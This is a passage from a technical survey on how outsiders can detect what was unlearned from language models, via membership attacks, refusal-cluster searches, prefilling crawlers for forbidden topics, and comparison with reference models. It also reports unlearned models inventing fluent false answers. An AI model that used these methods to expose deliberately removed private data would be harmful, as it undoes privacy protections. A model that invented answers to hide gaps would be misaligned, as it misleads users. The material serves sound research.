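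Tang and colleagues trained classifiers on 20,000 pictures, removed a random tenth, and tested the attacks on 200 forgotten and 200 unseen pictures. The table gives the share of forgotten pictures each attack identified on CIFAR-100, at the lowest false-positive rate Apollo could reach. Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate other models. SFR-on, like SalUn, takes into account which weights matter most.

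| Unlearning method | False positives | Apollo | U-LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 15.5% | 14.5% |
| SCRUB | 5.0% | 41.5% | 12.5% |
| Bad Teacher | 13.5% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| SalUn | 1.5% | 5.0% | 17.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| SFR-on | 1.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Retraining | 1.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

After gradient ascent, Apollo identified 31 of the 200 forgotten pictures and wrongly flagged only one unseen picture. It found almost nothing after retraining, as it should. It also found little after fine-tuning or SFR-on, so some approximate methods hide individual pictures well, at least from these attacks.

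U-LiRA did better than Apollo in some other tests. On CIFAR-10 it caught 68.5% of the pictures forgotten through gradient ascent, with a 6% false positive rate, while Apollo caught 18%. The unlearned model's probabilities can therefore separate forgotten from unseen examples if the attacker knows what to expect for each one. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage* finds that they barely separate the two groups, but it compares each group as a whole, mixing easy and hard pictures.

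These attacks do not transfer easily to language models. Apollo used 32 shadow models, and training 32 large language models would cost far more than most attackers can afford. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage* suggests training only small adapters on a shared model, but does not test this. Apollo's search also relies on changing pixels gradually, whereas an attacker can change a sentence only by replacing whole tokens.

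### Missing knowledge or an unclear question

High uncertainty can also come from the question itself. An attacker who ranks questions by entropy would then choose an ambiguous question over a forgotten one. Nan and colleagues try to separate the two causes by examining how a model's answers disagree. They ask the same question ten times, estimate the probability of each distinct answer from its frequency, and compute the entropy of those probabilities. Because this entropy is computed over whole answers instead of tokens, different wordings of one answer need not add to it. Nan and colleagues examine only questions with an entropy above 0.89. If they measure entropy in bits, a 6–4 split between two answers exceeds this threshold but a 7–3 split does not.

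A second language model then reads the ten answers and classifies the cause as an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge, or both. When asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, the first model sometimes named Robert Borden, who served until July, and sometimes Arthur Meighen, who took office that month. The cause was the ambiguous question, not a gap in knowledge. For a question about a flashlight, half the answers relied on the false premise that a battery stores electrical energy, and the second model identified the missing fact that it stores chemical energy.

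To check these diagnoses, Nan and colleagues rewrote the questions more clearly and asked them again. Uncertainty fell sharply where the diagnosis was ambiguity, but hardly at all where it was missing knowledge. An attacker could use the same check, which requires only the text of the answers, to remove ambiguous questions from a list of candidates. The remaining questions would cover both material the model never learned and material the developer removed.

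The check also assumes that a model without the answer will give varying answers. Desmet's model, which settled on Montreal, might give the same false answer every time. A model trained to say it doesn't know would repeat that reply, and if the attacker counted it as an answer, the entropy would be zero.

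## Refusals that cluster around the removed subject

If a model always replies "I don't know" to questions about Vasquez, the entropy of its output doesn't reveal the unlearning, but the reply itself is easy to notice. An outsider can recognize a refusal just by reading it, without knowing the correct answer, as they would need to in order to spot a false birthplace. Someone who sees only the model's text can therefore ask about one author after another and see which ones the refusals cluster around.

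Repeated refusals about the same subject can be strong evidence that it was the target, even if a single refusal is weak evidence. Suppose a model refuses 80% of questions about Vasquez and 5% of questions about each of the other 199 authors. Each refusal multiplies the odds that its subject is the target by 0.8/0.05, or 16. If the refusals are independent and every author starts with a 1 in 200 chance of being the target, one refusal about Vasquez raises the chance for Vasquez to 7%, a second to 56% and a third to 95%.

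### How often unlearned models refuse

This only works on models that refuse, and many don't. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested nine unlearning methods for honesty. They define a model as honest if it responds that it doesn't know what it has lost, and responds the same way when asked again. They asked each model about 1,200 of WMDP's hazardous biology questions without answer options and counted refusals by matching stock phrases. After each refusal, they asked the model whether it was really sure it didn't know. The table gives the percentage of questions that Zephyr-7B refused.

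| Model | Refused at first | Still refused after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85 | 1.53 |
| RMU | 1.36 | 0.19 |
| ME+GD | 3.58 | 3.10 |
| BLUR | 8.76 | 6.64 |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.41 | 26.17 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86 | 45.42 |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.31 | 63.00 |

BLUR is a variant of RMU designed to better preserve retained knowledge. ME+GD trains the model to spread its probability evenly on forget-set text. Gu and colleagues' ReVa redirects activations towards a refusal, much as LUNAR does.

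The model unlearned with RMU alone refused slightly fewer questions than the original. When Gu and colleagues asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn by its maker because of heart risks, the RMU model invented a description and the NPO model repeated meaningless tokens. In tests on a second model, which the paper labels both Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the versions unlearned with NPO and gradient difference each refused 0.21% of the questions, compared with 5.92% for the original. An outsider counting refusals would have found fewer around the removed subject than before unlearning.

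The NPO figure probably reflects the damage to the model more than the NPO method itself. The NPO version of Zephyr answered only 53 general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 1,591 for the original, and had stopped following instructions altogether, so it couldn't produce a coherent refusal. The search experiments below show that less damaged NPO models can.

Multiple-choice tests can be misleading about how readily these models express ignorance. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option, and the second model chose it 71.01% of the time after NPO. When they replaced that text with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California, the model still chose the fifth option 71.12% of the time, so it was avoiding the first four positions regardless of what the fifth contained.

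A model can also refuse questions about a subject it still knows. Training the second model to say "I don't know", without any other unlearning, made it refuse 15% of the biology questions, but its multiple-choice accuracy on the subject fell only from 71.1% to 70.7%. A cluster of refusals may therefore reveal the target subject even when the developer has removed almost none of the model's knowledge of it.

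Honesty in this sense conflicts with hiding the target. ReVa raised refusals on hazardous biology from under 2% to 61%, while the model answered as many general-knowledge questions correctly as the original (1,592 against 1,591). An outsider could use that contrast to infer the removed subject. A fluent made-up answer, which Gu and colleagues count as dishonest, would hide the target better from anyone who couldn't check it.

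Pressing the model on a refusal tends to weaken the signal. Over five rounds of follow-up questions, ReVa's refusal rate fell from 64% to 25%, so someone mapping refusals would do better to start a new conversation for each question.

### Searching for the refusals

Au and colleagues built Targeted Active Search to find a cluster of refusals with a limited number of questions. The attacker has only the model's text output and some retained prompts, and must construct the questions instead of choosing them from a finished list.

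The attacker first removes every name from the retained prompts to get a list of names (*entities*) and a list of question *templates*, such as "Where was … born?". Any name can go into any template. TOFU contains many phrasings of the same question, so Au and colleagues used Llama-3-8B to reduce the 3,606 distinct templates to 74 standard ones. They kept the 30 that call for a short factual answer, since those answers are less likely to ramble.

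The attack gives each reply a refusal score between 0 and 1. A reply scores 1 if it matches any of a long list of expressions, from "I cannot" to "I'm drawing a blank". Otherwise, its score depends on how closely its meaning resembles 21 reference refusals. One rule excludes ordinary negative answers such as "there is no information about her pseudonyms", which scores 0 because it describes the author and not the model's own ignorance. The list of expressions also includes a few canned deflections that some of the unlearned models produced, so Au and colleagues had probably read such replies when they wrote it. An attacker facing an unfamiliar model might need to adjust the list.

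The attacker keeps a running estimate for each entity in the form of a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a rate. It has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and a mean of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Every entity starts at Beta(1, 1), with a mean of 0.5. When a question names a single entity and the reply scores $y$, the update is

$$(\alpha,\beta)\leftarrow\begin{cases}(\alpha+4,\ \beta) & y\ge \tfrac12\\(\alpha,\ \beta+1) & y<\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

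A refusal therefore counts four times as much as an ordinary answer. Here are four invented rounds of questions about Vasquez and a retained author, Chukwu Akabueze.

| Question | Vasquez | Posterior | Mean | Akabueze | Posterior | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | – | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 |
| Birthplace | refusal | Beta(5, 1) | 0.83 | answer | Beta(1, 2) | 0.33 |
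| Parents | refusal | Beta(9, 1) | 0.90 | answer | Beta(1, 3) | 0.25 |
| Prize | answer | Beta(9, 2) | 0.82 | refusal | Beta(5, 3) | 0.63 |
| Home town | refusal | Beta(13, 2) | 0.87 | answer | Beta(5, 4) | 0.56 |

The single refusal about the prize raises Akabueze's mean from 0.25 to 0.63, even though the model may simply never have learned the fact. Twelve ordinary answers would bring the mean back to 0.25. If a model refuses a fraction $p$ of the questions about someone, the mean settles near $4p/(1+3p)$. A refusal rate of 50% gives 0.80 and one of 90% gives 0.97, so the means understate the difference between frequent and near-constant refusal.

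Au and colleagues justify the extra weight with a likelihood ratio. Let $p_1$ be the chance of a refusal for a forgotten entity and $p_0$ the chance for a retained one. A refusal adds $\log(p_1/p_0)$ to the log-odds that the entity is the target, and an ordinary answer adds $\log\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$. When $p_1$ is near 1 and $p_0$ is small, the second term is strongly negative, not close to zero as they argue, because a model that nearly always refuses about its target would seldom give an ordinary answer about it. With $p_1=0.9$ and $p_0=0.05$, the two terms are 2.9 and −2.3, far from a four-to-one ratio. The chosen weight fits a model that refuses a little under half the time when asked about a forgotten entity. That rate could well be realistic here, since some facts about the target stay in the retain set.

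Each template also has a Beta distribution, but refusals lower its mean. A template that draws refusals about everyone is little help in identifying the removed subject, so the attacker gradually stops using it.

The search has three phases:

1. A warm-up, on up to 20% of the query budget, spreads questions over the names and templates.
2. *Thompson sampling* takes at least 70%. Before each question, the attacker draws one random value from every distribution and uses the name and the template with the highest draws. Names with high means come up often, but untested ones still get a turn. A name at Beta(1, 1) would outdraw Vasquez's Beta(13, 2) about 13% of the time.
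3. A confirmation phase uses the last 10% to ask the same questions, equally often, about each of the leading names, and ranks these names by their average refusal score.

The second phase may leave one name with thirty questions and its nearest rival with two, so the third phase corrects for this imbalance. Finally, the attacker puts the winning name into every template and keeps the questions that draw a strong refusal as the reconstructed forget prompts.

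### What the search recovered

Au and colleagues tested three unlearning methods (DPO, NPO and LUNAR) on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, using DUSK, PISTOL and TOFU, with three random seeds per combination. The simpler strategies in the table use the same refusal score. Greedy search repeatedly picks the candidate with the highest score so far. UCB ranks candidates by average score plus a bonus for rarely tried ones. *Prompt recall* is the share of forgotten questions that the attack reconstructs, and *prompt precision* is the share of reconstructed questions that match a forgotten one.

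| Measure | DUSK | PISTOL | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity accuracy, random search | 0.852 | 0.296 | 0.185 |
| Entity accuracy, greedy search | 0.407 | 0.296 | 0.333 |
| Entity accuracy, UCB | 0.926 | 0.852 | 0.875 |
| Entity accuracy, exhaustive search | 1.000 | 0.889 | out of memory |
| Entity accuracy, Targeted Active Search | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Prompt recall, Targeted Active Search | 0.861 | 0.954 | 0.873 |
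| Prompt precision, Targeted Active Search | 0.680 | 0.658 | 0.576 |
| Queries, Targeted Active Search | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The attack identified the right target in every run, but the tests used only one target per dataset, which on TOFU was Jaime Vasquez. The perfect score shows that the attack works across models, methods and random seeds. It is much weaker evidence that the attack would work for the other 199 authors in TOFU, some of whom might have more common names or facts that the models had learned less well.

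The recall and precision figures use a loose definition of a match. Llama-3-8B counted a reconstructed question as a match if it concerned the same person and broad topic as a forgotten one, even if it asked for a different fact. For example, "When was Jaime Vasquez born?" matched a question about whether the details of Vasquez's birth are documented. The unlearned model also refused a question about veterinary themes in Vasquez's books, but that question matched nothing in the forget set. An attacker would therefore get a list that includes the areas of Vasquez's life the developer removed and many that the developer left alone.

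The savings on TOFU are smaller than they look. Au and colleagues compare their 5,000 queries with an exhaustive search of 804,138, which is 223 names times all 3,606 original templates. But the attack used only 30 templates, and trying every name in each of those would take 6,690 queries. With an early-stopping rule that assumes exactly one target, the attack needed 2,488 queries, a little over a third of 6,690.

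The rewritten templates may also explain the lead over UCB on TOFU. When Au and colleagues ran their own search on the original templates, its accuracy dropped to 0.875, the same as UCB's. All the errors were on Gemma, mainly with LUNAR, where the model refused questions about Vasquez in much the same way as questions about people it had not been trained on.

### Refusals about linked companies

Exhaustive search asked all 18,216 questions but still failed in some PISTOL runs because the refusals spread beyond the forgotten contract. Au and colleagues found that a model made to forget the link between X and Y may also refuse questions about X and a third company, or about the same pair in reverse order. These *collateral refusals* are another form of the collateral damage described earlier. They leave several pairs with nearly equal scores, which the search can't separate. Exhaustive search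 scored 0.889, as one failure among the nine combinations of model and method would produce, so its disadvantage rests on very few cases.

Collateral refusals harmed greedy search far more. The search queried the true pair in 85.2% of runs but ranked it first in only 29.6%, because it had usually settled on a neighbour.

Targeted Active Search scores each company separately instead of scoring each pair. After a refusal, it divides four points between the two companies in proportion to their current means. If these are 0.8 and 0.4, the first company receives two-thirds of the points and the second one-third. An ordinary answer adds a full point against each. Evidence from one pair therefore carries over to every other pair that shares a company with it.

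Even so, with the Beta means alone and no confirmation phase, accuracy on PISTOL never rose above 0.75, however many queries Au and colleagues allowed. In the confirmation phase, the attacker fixes the company with the clearest lead over its rivals and tests possible partners against it on equal terms. With this phase, accuracy rose from 0.33 at 100 queries to 0.89 at 200 and nearly 1.000 at 300.

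### When the developer removed two authors

An outsider doesn't know how many targets to look for. Au and colleagues made models forget two people at once, using two pairs on DUSK and two on TOFU, with nine runs for each pair. The attack ranked both targets above everyone else in every run, but deciding how many people on the list were targets was harder.

| Pair | Runs naming one | Runs naming two | Runs naming three | Prompt recall |
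|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSK, first pair | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0.969 |
| DUSK, second pair | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.824 |
| TOFU, first pair | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.590 |
| TOFU, second pair | 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.972 |

The attack cuts the ranked list at the largest gap between neighbouring refusal scores. If the top two names are the targets and the highest scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the largest gap comes after the second name, so the attack finds both. If the scores are instead 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the largest gap comes after the first name, and the attack misses the second target because the model refuses questions about it less often.

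This rule would also select at least one author even if the developer had removed nobody, because every list of unequal scores has a largest gap. Like Ko and colleagues' search for knowledge holes, the attack lacks a baseline, since Au and colleagues don't report running it on models that hadn't undergone unlearning.

### Suppressing the answer does not hide the question

Developers usually judge unlearning by whether the old answer still comes out. One common measure is forget ROUGE-1, the share of the old answer's words that appear in the model's reply. For NPO on PISTOL it was 0.000, so the answers had gone completely. The attack still reconstructed 96.1% of the forgotten questions. Averages over the three datasets show the same lack of connection:

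| Method | Forget ROUGE-1 | Prompt recall | Prompt precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.041 | 0.943 | 0.530 |
| LUNAR | 0.124 | 0.780 | 0.799 |
| DPO | 0.227 | 0.966 | 0.586 |

NPO suppressed the answers best and was almost as easy to search as DPO, which suppressed them worst. Across the nine combinations of method and dataset, the correlation between forget ROUGE-1 and prompt recall is about 0.06. Nine points are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but a developer can't take a low ROUGE score as a sign that the target is safe.

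LUNAR's refusals were the most precise. The questions its models refused were usually in the forget set, but they refused fewer of the forgotten questions than the DPO and NPO models did. The DPO and NPO models refused a wider range of questions about the target, so their refusals exposed nearly the whole forget set but also included some questions outside it.

A developer could try to hide Vasquez by making the model refuse questions about ten authors instead of one, but each extra refusal would sacrifice knowledge the developer wanted to keep, and the attacker would still learn which group to examine. Wider refusals may also do little to hide the target. In PISTOL, refusals spread by accident, and the search still found the right pair every time. Au and colleagues also doubt that varying the wording would help, because their score covers meaning as well as phrases and accumulates over many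 questions. They would prefer models whose replies to forgotten and ordinary questions an observer can't tell apart, but they don't build such a model or test any defence.

Fluent false answers, like those from Gu and colleagues' RMU model, come closer to that goal because the attack would score them as ordinary replies. Nonsense offers less protection because an attacker could replace the refusal score with one that detects gibberish and keep the rest of the search unchanged.

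### Does the attack need a candidate list?

In their threat model, Au and colleagues assume that the forgotten entity appears in both the forget set and the retain set, because a developer would typically remove someone's private facts and keep the public ones. The names in the retained prompts therefore form a candidate set that always contains the target, which considerably qualifies their description of the attacker as having no such pool. The set consists of 71 people on DUSK, 223 names on TOFU and 552 ordered pairs of companies on PISTOL.

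The attacker works without a list of complete questions, which is an advance on choosing from such a list. But in the usual TOFU test, the developer removes all 20 questions about Vasquez, so the retained prompts would not mention Vasquez and the search could never try the name. Au and colleagues acknowledge that their attack becomes much harder if the target is missing from the retained data, and they suggest generating names from outside knowledge instead.

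The retained prompts may also reveal too much on these benchmarks. TOFU has exactly 20 questions for every author, so anyone with the full retain set could identify Vasquez by counting questions, without querying the model. Au and colleagues count their 3,606 templates over all 4,000 TOFU questions, including the forgotten ones. If the search drew on that whole pool, some of its templates came from the questions it was supposed to reconstruct.

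Outside a benchmark, an attacker would rarely have the retain set. For the clinical assistant, they could start from lists of patients and treatments, if they had them. For a general chatbot, they could take names from an encyclopedia, but the model would refuse questions about many obscure people because it knows nothing about them, and safety training causes other refusals.

### Names that ChatGPT would not say

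Members of the public did this kind of search by hand around the start of December 2024. Whenever a prompt contained the name David Mayer, ChatGPT returned an error and ended the conversation. According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, this happened even when users spelled the name backwards and asked ChatGPT to read it from right to left. The names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, caused the same error. Willison (2024), in *3rd December 2024*, lists three more names: Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

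The users had no earlier version of ChatGPT for comparison, so they could only try names and look for the unmistakable error. Zittrain and Turley had both published work that the New York Times cites in its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. To test whether this explained the errors, 404 Media entered the names of other writers whose work the suit cites. None of them caused an error, which counted against that explanation.

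Willison notes that the problem affected only the consumer apps and not the API, the interface through which programmers use OpenAI's models, so the block was in software around the model and was not unlearning. Someone who had only the app could not have worked this out from the error message, because they also needed to see how the model responded through the API.

Finding the blocked names did not fully explain why they were blocked. Deccan Herald's *Explained*, a reprint of a New York Times report, gives likely reasons for two. Hood, an Australian mayor, had taken legal action after ChatGPT falsely claimed that police had arrested him for bribery, and Turley had complained that it referred to sexual harassment accusations that seem never to have existed. Scorza, an Italian data-protection expert, had written about using the right to be forgotten to delete ChatGPT's data on him, and Techdirt's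 *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* infers that OpenAI responded by blocking his name. Zittrain said he had made no such request.

The search found the exact string that was blocked, "David Mayer", but not which person it referred to or why it was blocked. Some users suspected an heir to the Rothschild banking family. The Deccan Herald report concerns a theatre professor who had trouble with banks and airlines for years because a Chechen rebel had used his name as an alias. OpenAI said only that a tool had flagged the name by mistake. It soon removed the block, but the other names kept causing errors. The block also affected everyone else called David Mayer. A report in the AI Incident Database (2024) describes a teacher who could not get help sorting a class list because it included a pupil with that name.

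People can ask OpenAI to keep information about them out of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains how and says this prevents the information from appearing in responses, but it doesn't mention changing the model. A cluster of refusals around a person's name in a commercial chatbot could therefore come from a filter on an unaltered model.

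### Asking a model what it avoids

Another line of research gets the candidates from the model itself instead of from a list of names. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tried to list every topic that a model refuses to discuss. They used *prefilling*, in which the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. If the investigator starts the reply with a statement that the model remembers the full list of forbidden topics, followed by "(1)", the model tends to fill in the list.

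The search starts from the phrase "a sensitive topic" and keeps up to ten terms from each reply. For every new term, the model writes six requests about it and then tries to answer them. If the model refuses to write or answer the requests at least half the time, the search adds the term to its list and uses it as a starting point for further questions, which tend to lead to related terms.

Rager and colleagues tested their crawler on Tulu-3-8B, whose developers have published its safety training data. The crawler found 31 of the 36 topics in that data according to the paper's abstract, or 30 according to its breakdown by category. Asking the model directly for its forbidden topics found 28, with fewer prompts. The crawler was more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model, where it found refusals about Taiwan, protests, human rights and other subjects sensitive for the Chinese Communist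 Party. Asking directly had missed nearly all of these.

Reasoning models normally write out some working before they answer, but the DeepSeek model usually left the working blank before a refusal. In a balanced sample of 300 responses, blank working preceded 96% of the refusals. Blank working by itself was a poor test for refusal, because about 40% of the responses that had it were not refusals. Many of those were short harmless answers, and others were longer answers that followed the party's official positions.

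Nobody has tried the crawler on an unlearned model. It would avoid the main weakness of Targeted Active Search, since the target would not have to be on the attacker's list. But it can only find Vasquez if the model still produces the name when prompted for topics it avoids. That seems plausible for a model that has only learned to refuse, and unlikely for one that has lost its knowledge of the subject. The investigator must also be able to write the start of the model's reply, which most commercial interfaces did not allow in 2025.

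Refusals can also depend on the exact version of the model. Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1-70B to remove its political censorship. At full 16-bit precision, the retrained model answered questions on every political topic that Rager and colleagues tried, but after it was rounded to 8 bits, which makes a model cheaper to run, it again refused ten groups of those topics. An outsider could therefore find a cluster of refusals that the developer had deliberately trained away and never seen in testing. Rager and colleagues acknowledge that their crawler can't establish whether a developer intended a refusal or the model generalised it from other examples, and they see no way to tell without the training data.

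## Comparing the model with models from other families

An investigator can recognise a refusal on its own, but to interpret a low score they need to know what score to expect. Without the original model, they can estimate this from other models. If models of about the same general ability usually answer half of virology questions correctly, and this one answers fewer than a third, someone may have removed its knowledge of virology. The comparison can also detect unlearning in models that give fluent false answers, which a search for refusals would miss.

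These other models are *reference models*. They usually come from different families, meaning that other developers trained them separately.

### The expected score

The calculation has five steps:

1. Give the examined model and all the reference models the same questions, in the same format.
2. For each subject $s$, measure every model's general ability $g$ as its average accuracy on all the other subjects. Leaving out $s$ prevents a removal from lowering its own baseline.
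3. Fit a curve through the reference models' scores. For questions with four options, a suitable choice is $f_s(g)=0.25+0.75\,\sigma(\alpha_s+\beta_s g)$, which rises from the guessing rate towards 100%.
4. Subtract the expected score $f_s(g)$ from the examined model's observed score $y_s$. The difference is the *residual*.
5. Divide the residual by the standard deviation of the reference models' own residuals:

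$$z_s=\frac{y_s-f_s(g)}{\mathrm{sd}_r\big(y_{r,s}-f_s(g_r)\big)},$$

where $r$ runs over the reference models. The research group Epoch AI publishes logistic curves of this kind for whole benchmarks, with the expected score at each level of its general capability index.

The following numbers are invented. Each subject has 100 questions, and the reference models' residuals have a standard deviation of 6 points.

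| Subject | Expected | Observed | Residual | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College mathematics | 33 | 30 | −3 | −0.5 |
| Virology | 52 | 31 | −21 | −3.5 |
| Computer security | 68 | 55 | −13 | −2.2 |
| College biology | 65 | 66 | +1 | +0.2 |

Mathematics has the lowest score, but models of this ability usually do badly at it. Computer security has a respectable score that is still well below what is expected. Comparing each score with the expected one therefore keeps an investigator from suspecting mathematics merely because its raw score is low, as might happen with Zephyr.

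Residuals also cancel damage that affects every subject equally, and this can hide a target. Virology would probably not have stood out after unlearning with SSD, which lowered the overall score even more.

### False alarms among many subjects

Part of the spread comes from the limited number of questions. If a model's true accuracy is $p$, its measured accuracy on $n$ questions has a standard error of about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 60% accuracy on 100 questions, that is $\sqrt{0.6\times0.4/100}$, or 4.9 percentage points.

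An investigator who checks many subjects will find some low scores by chance. If residuals follow a normal distribution, 2.3% of them fall more than two standard deviations below expectation. Across MMLU's 57 subjects, a model that had unlearned nothing would produce $57\times0.023\approx1.3$ false alarms on average. If the subjects are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 73%.

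The investigator can keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% by dividing 0.05 by 57, the number of subjects, and flagging only subjects with a p-value below 0.00088 (3.13 standard deviations). In the table, virology meets this threshold but computer security does not. With 100 questions and no other source of variation, a subject's score would have to fall about 15 points below expectation to be flagged.

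The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th with $0.05k/57$, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged subjects. Computer security, with a p-value of about 0.015, would still not be flagged unless many other subjects also had low p-values.

### How many questions a narrow target needs

Suppose the expected accuracy on a topic is $p_0$ and unlearning has lowered it to $p_1$. To detect the drop 80% of the time, the investigator needs about

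$$n=\left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

questions, where $z_\alpha$ is the threshold in standard deviations. It rises from 3.13 for 57 candidates to 4.42 for 10,000.

| Accuracy falls from 60% to | Questions per topic, 57 candidates | Questions per topic, 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (guessing) | 30 | 50 |
| 50% | 380 | 670 |
| 55% | 1,500 | 2,700 |

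A complete loss of knowledge is easy to detect once someone has written questions about the right topic. Most of the work is in covering all the other topics, since 50 questions on each of 10,000 topics would make half a million. Detecting a smaller loss, such as the 3.6-point fall in accuracy that Su and colleagues measured, would take roughly 3,000 questions per topic even with only 57 candidate topics.

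These figures assume that the expected score is exactly right. But model families differ in their strengths, and asking more questions doesn't reduce that variation. If it has a standard deviation of 3.3 points, no number of questions would reliably reveal a drop of less than about 10 points at the stricter threshold.

A narrow removal also has little effect on a broad test's score. If 5 of the 100 questions in a subject concern influenza, and accuracy on those five falls from 60% to the 25% expected from guessing, the subject's expected score drops by only 1.75 points, about a third of its standard error. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026), models made to unlearn one algorithm at a time kept substantial performance on a general coding benchmark and a mathematics competition.

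The same experiments show that even questions about the exact target can mislead. With detailed hints, versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct that had unlearned the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform, a step in data compression, worked it out in 37.5% of attempts, compared with 0.8% for the original model. An investigator who included such hints would have found the unlearned model unusually good at what the developer had removed.

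### How well other families predict a score

The approach depends on being able to predict one model's results from those of others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) provided the best-known early evidence for this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They looked for a few factors underlying the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks. One factor, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three explained about 97%. A single S-shaped curve based on these factors predicted results on other tasks across families, including stronger models' results from those of weaker ones.

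Those models are now old, but Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, found a similar pattern among recent ones. Their table covers 84 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the scores filled in. Their method, BenchPress, first stretches the percentage scale so that differences near 0 and 100 count for more, then standardises each benchmark. It predicts the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

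$$\hat x_{mb}=\bar x+(\bar x_m-\bar x)+(\bar x_b-\bar x)+(UV^\top)_{mb}.$$

Here $\bar x$ is the overall average, $\bar x_m$ is the model's average and $\bar x_b$ is the benchmark's average. The last term is a two-factor correction that captures which kinds of benchmark suit which models.

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 points. If the errors were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be about 6.8 points, and in a search through 57 subjects, a shortfall would have to be about 21 points to stand out from prediction error. The real errors have heavier tails, so large errors on untouched models are more common than a normal distribution would predict.

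They also predicted the scores of 27 models using only data from earlier releases, which is closer to an investigator's situation. With five of the new model's scores known, the median error was 4.83 points. With ten known, it was 2.57, but this figure understates the error on the unknown scores because the known ones are counted as predictions with zero error.

Evidence of unlearning would have to come from the part of a model's scores that general factors don't explain, but ordinary differences between developers affect that part too. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, general capability explains only about half the variation in scores. The next factor, which is of borderline statistical significance, mostly separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models did better than expected at tasks that involve operating a computer and worse at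 vision and advanced mathematics. The weakness in mathematics is more likely to come from a focus on other skills than from unlearning, but someone comparing an early Claude model with other families could mistake it for unlearning.

The share of variation explained depends heavily on which models and benchmarks are used. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that two factors explain over 90%, but they calculated this on small complete blocks of their table, one with 13 benchmarks and only six models. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks overall, 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. Related tests therefore predict each other slightly better, but using them to set the baseline is risky because if unlearning virology also damages biology, a baseline that relies on biology will be too low.

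### Subjects and single questions

Whole benchmarks are much broader than most targets. *Item response models*, which come from the study of human exams, work at the level of single questions. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fitted one separately to each of MMLU's 57 subjects, with data from 6,544 model entries. The chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

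$$\mu_{ij}=\sigma\big(1.702\,a_j(\theta_i-b_j)\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability in the subject, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ is its *discrimination*, which measures how sharply success depends on ability.

Discrimination, which measures how well a question separates strong models from weak ones, averaged 1.93 in high school government and politics but 0.16 in high school mathematics, where 121 of the 270 questions did not separate the two. A shortfall in government would therefore be clear, but scores might barely change if mathematics had been removed. An investigator could drop the uninformative questions. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) reports that many of them have the wrong answer marked as correct.

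Even within one subject, high school government and politics, models derived from Mistral formed a separate band on the graph, with higher estimated ability than other models with the same average score. The band disappeared when Takayama and Shimizu weighted the questions by discrimination, but they point out that this follows from the mathematics of their statistical model and that the families may still differ.

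Two models can also have the same overall ability but different profiles. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found this among 1,348 models in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*. Two variants of Llama-3-70B, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, but OpenBuddy was better at ordering adjectives and Smaug at a type of logic puzzle. If models with the same base can differ like this, an investigator should expect at least as much variation between families.

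Some apparent gaps in knowledge came from a bias toward certain answer letters. Two Mistral-7B variants scored almost equally on a task about humorous changes to names, but one did about 30 points better when the correct answer was A, and the other about 35 points better when it was C. If most of the correct answers in a small subject happen to be C, a bias against that letter would look like missing knowledge. Unlearning can itself create this kind of bias, as with Gu and colleagues' model that kept choosing the fifth option. Shuffling the options, or scoring the text of each answer instead of its letter, would reduce the problem.

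Luo and colleagues place models and questions on a shared map:

$$\mathrm{logit}(p_{mi})=\theta_m+\beta_i-\|z_m-w_i\|,$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's overall level, $\beta_i$ is how easy the question is, and the last term is the distance between their positions $z_m$ and $w_i$. A removed topic might appear as a group of questions unusually far from the model, even if nobody had labelled the topic in advance. But the map has only two dimensions, and on one benchmark much of its structure reflected which answer was correct, so a narrow topic might not be visible on it.

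### ConStat and scores that are too high

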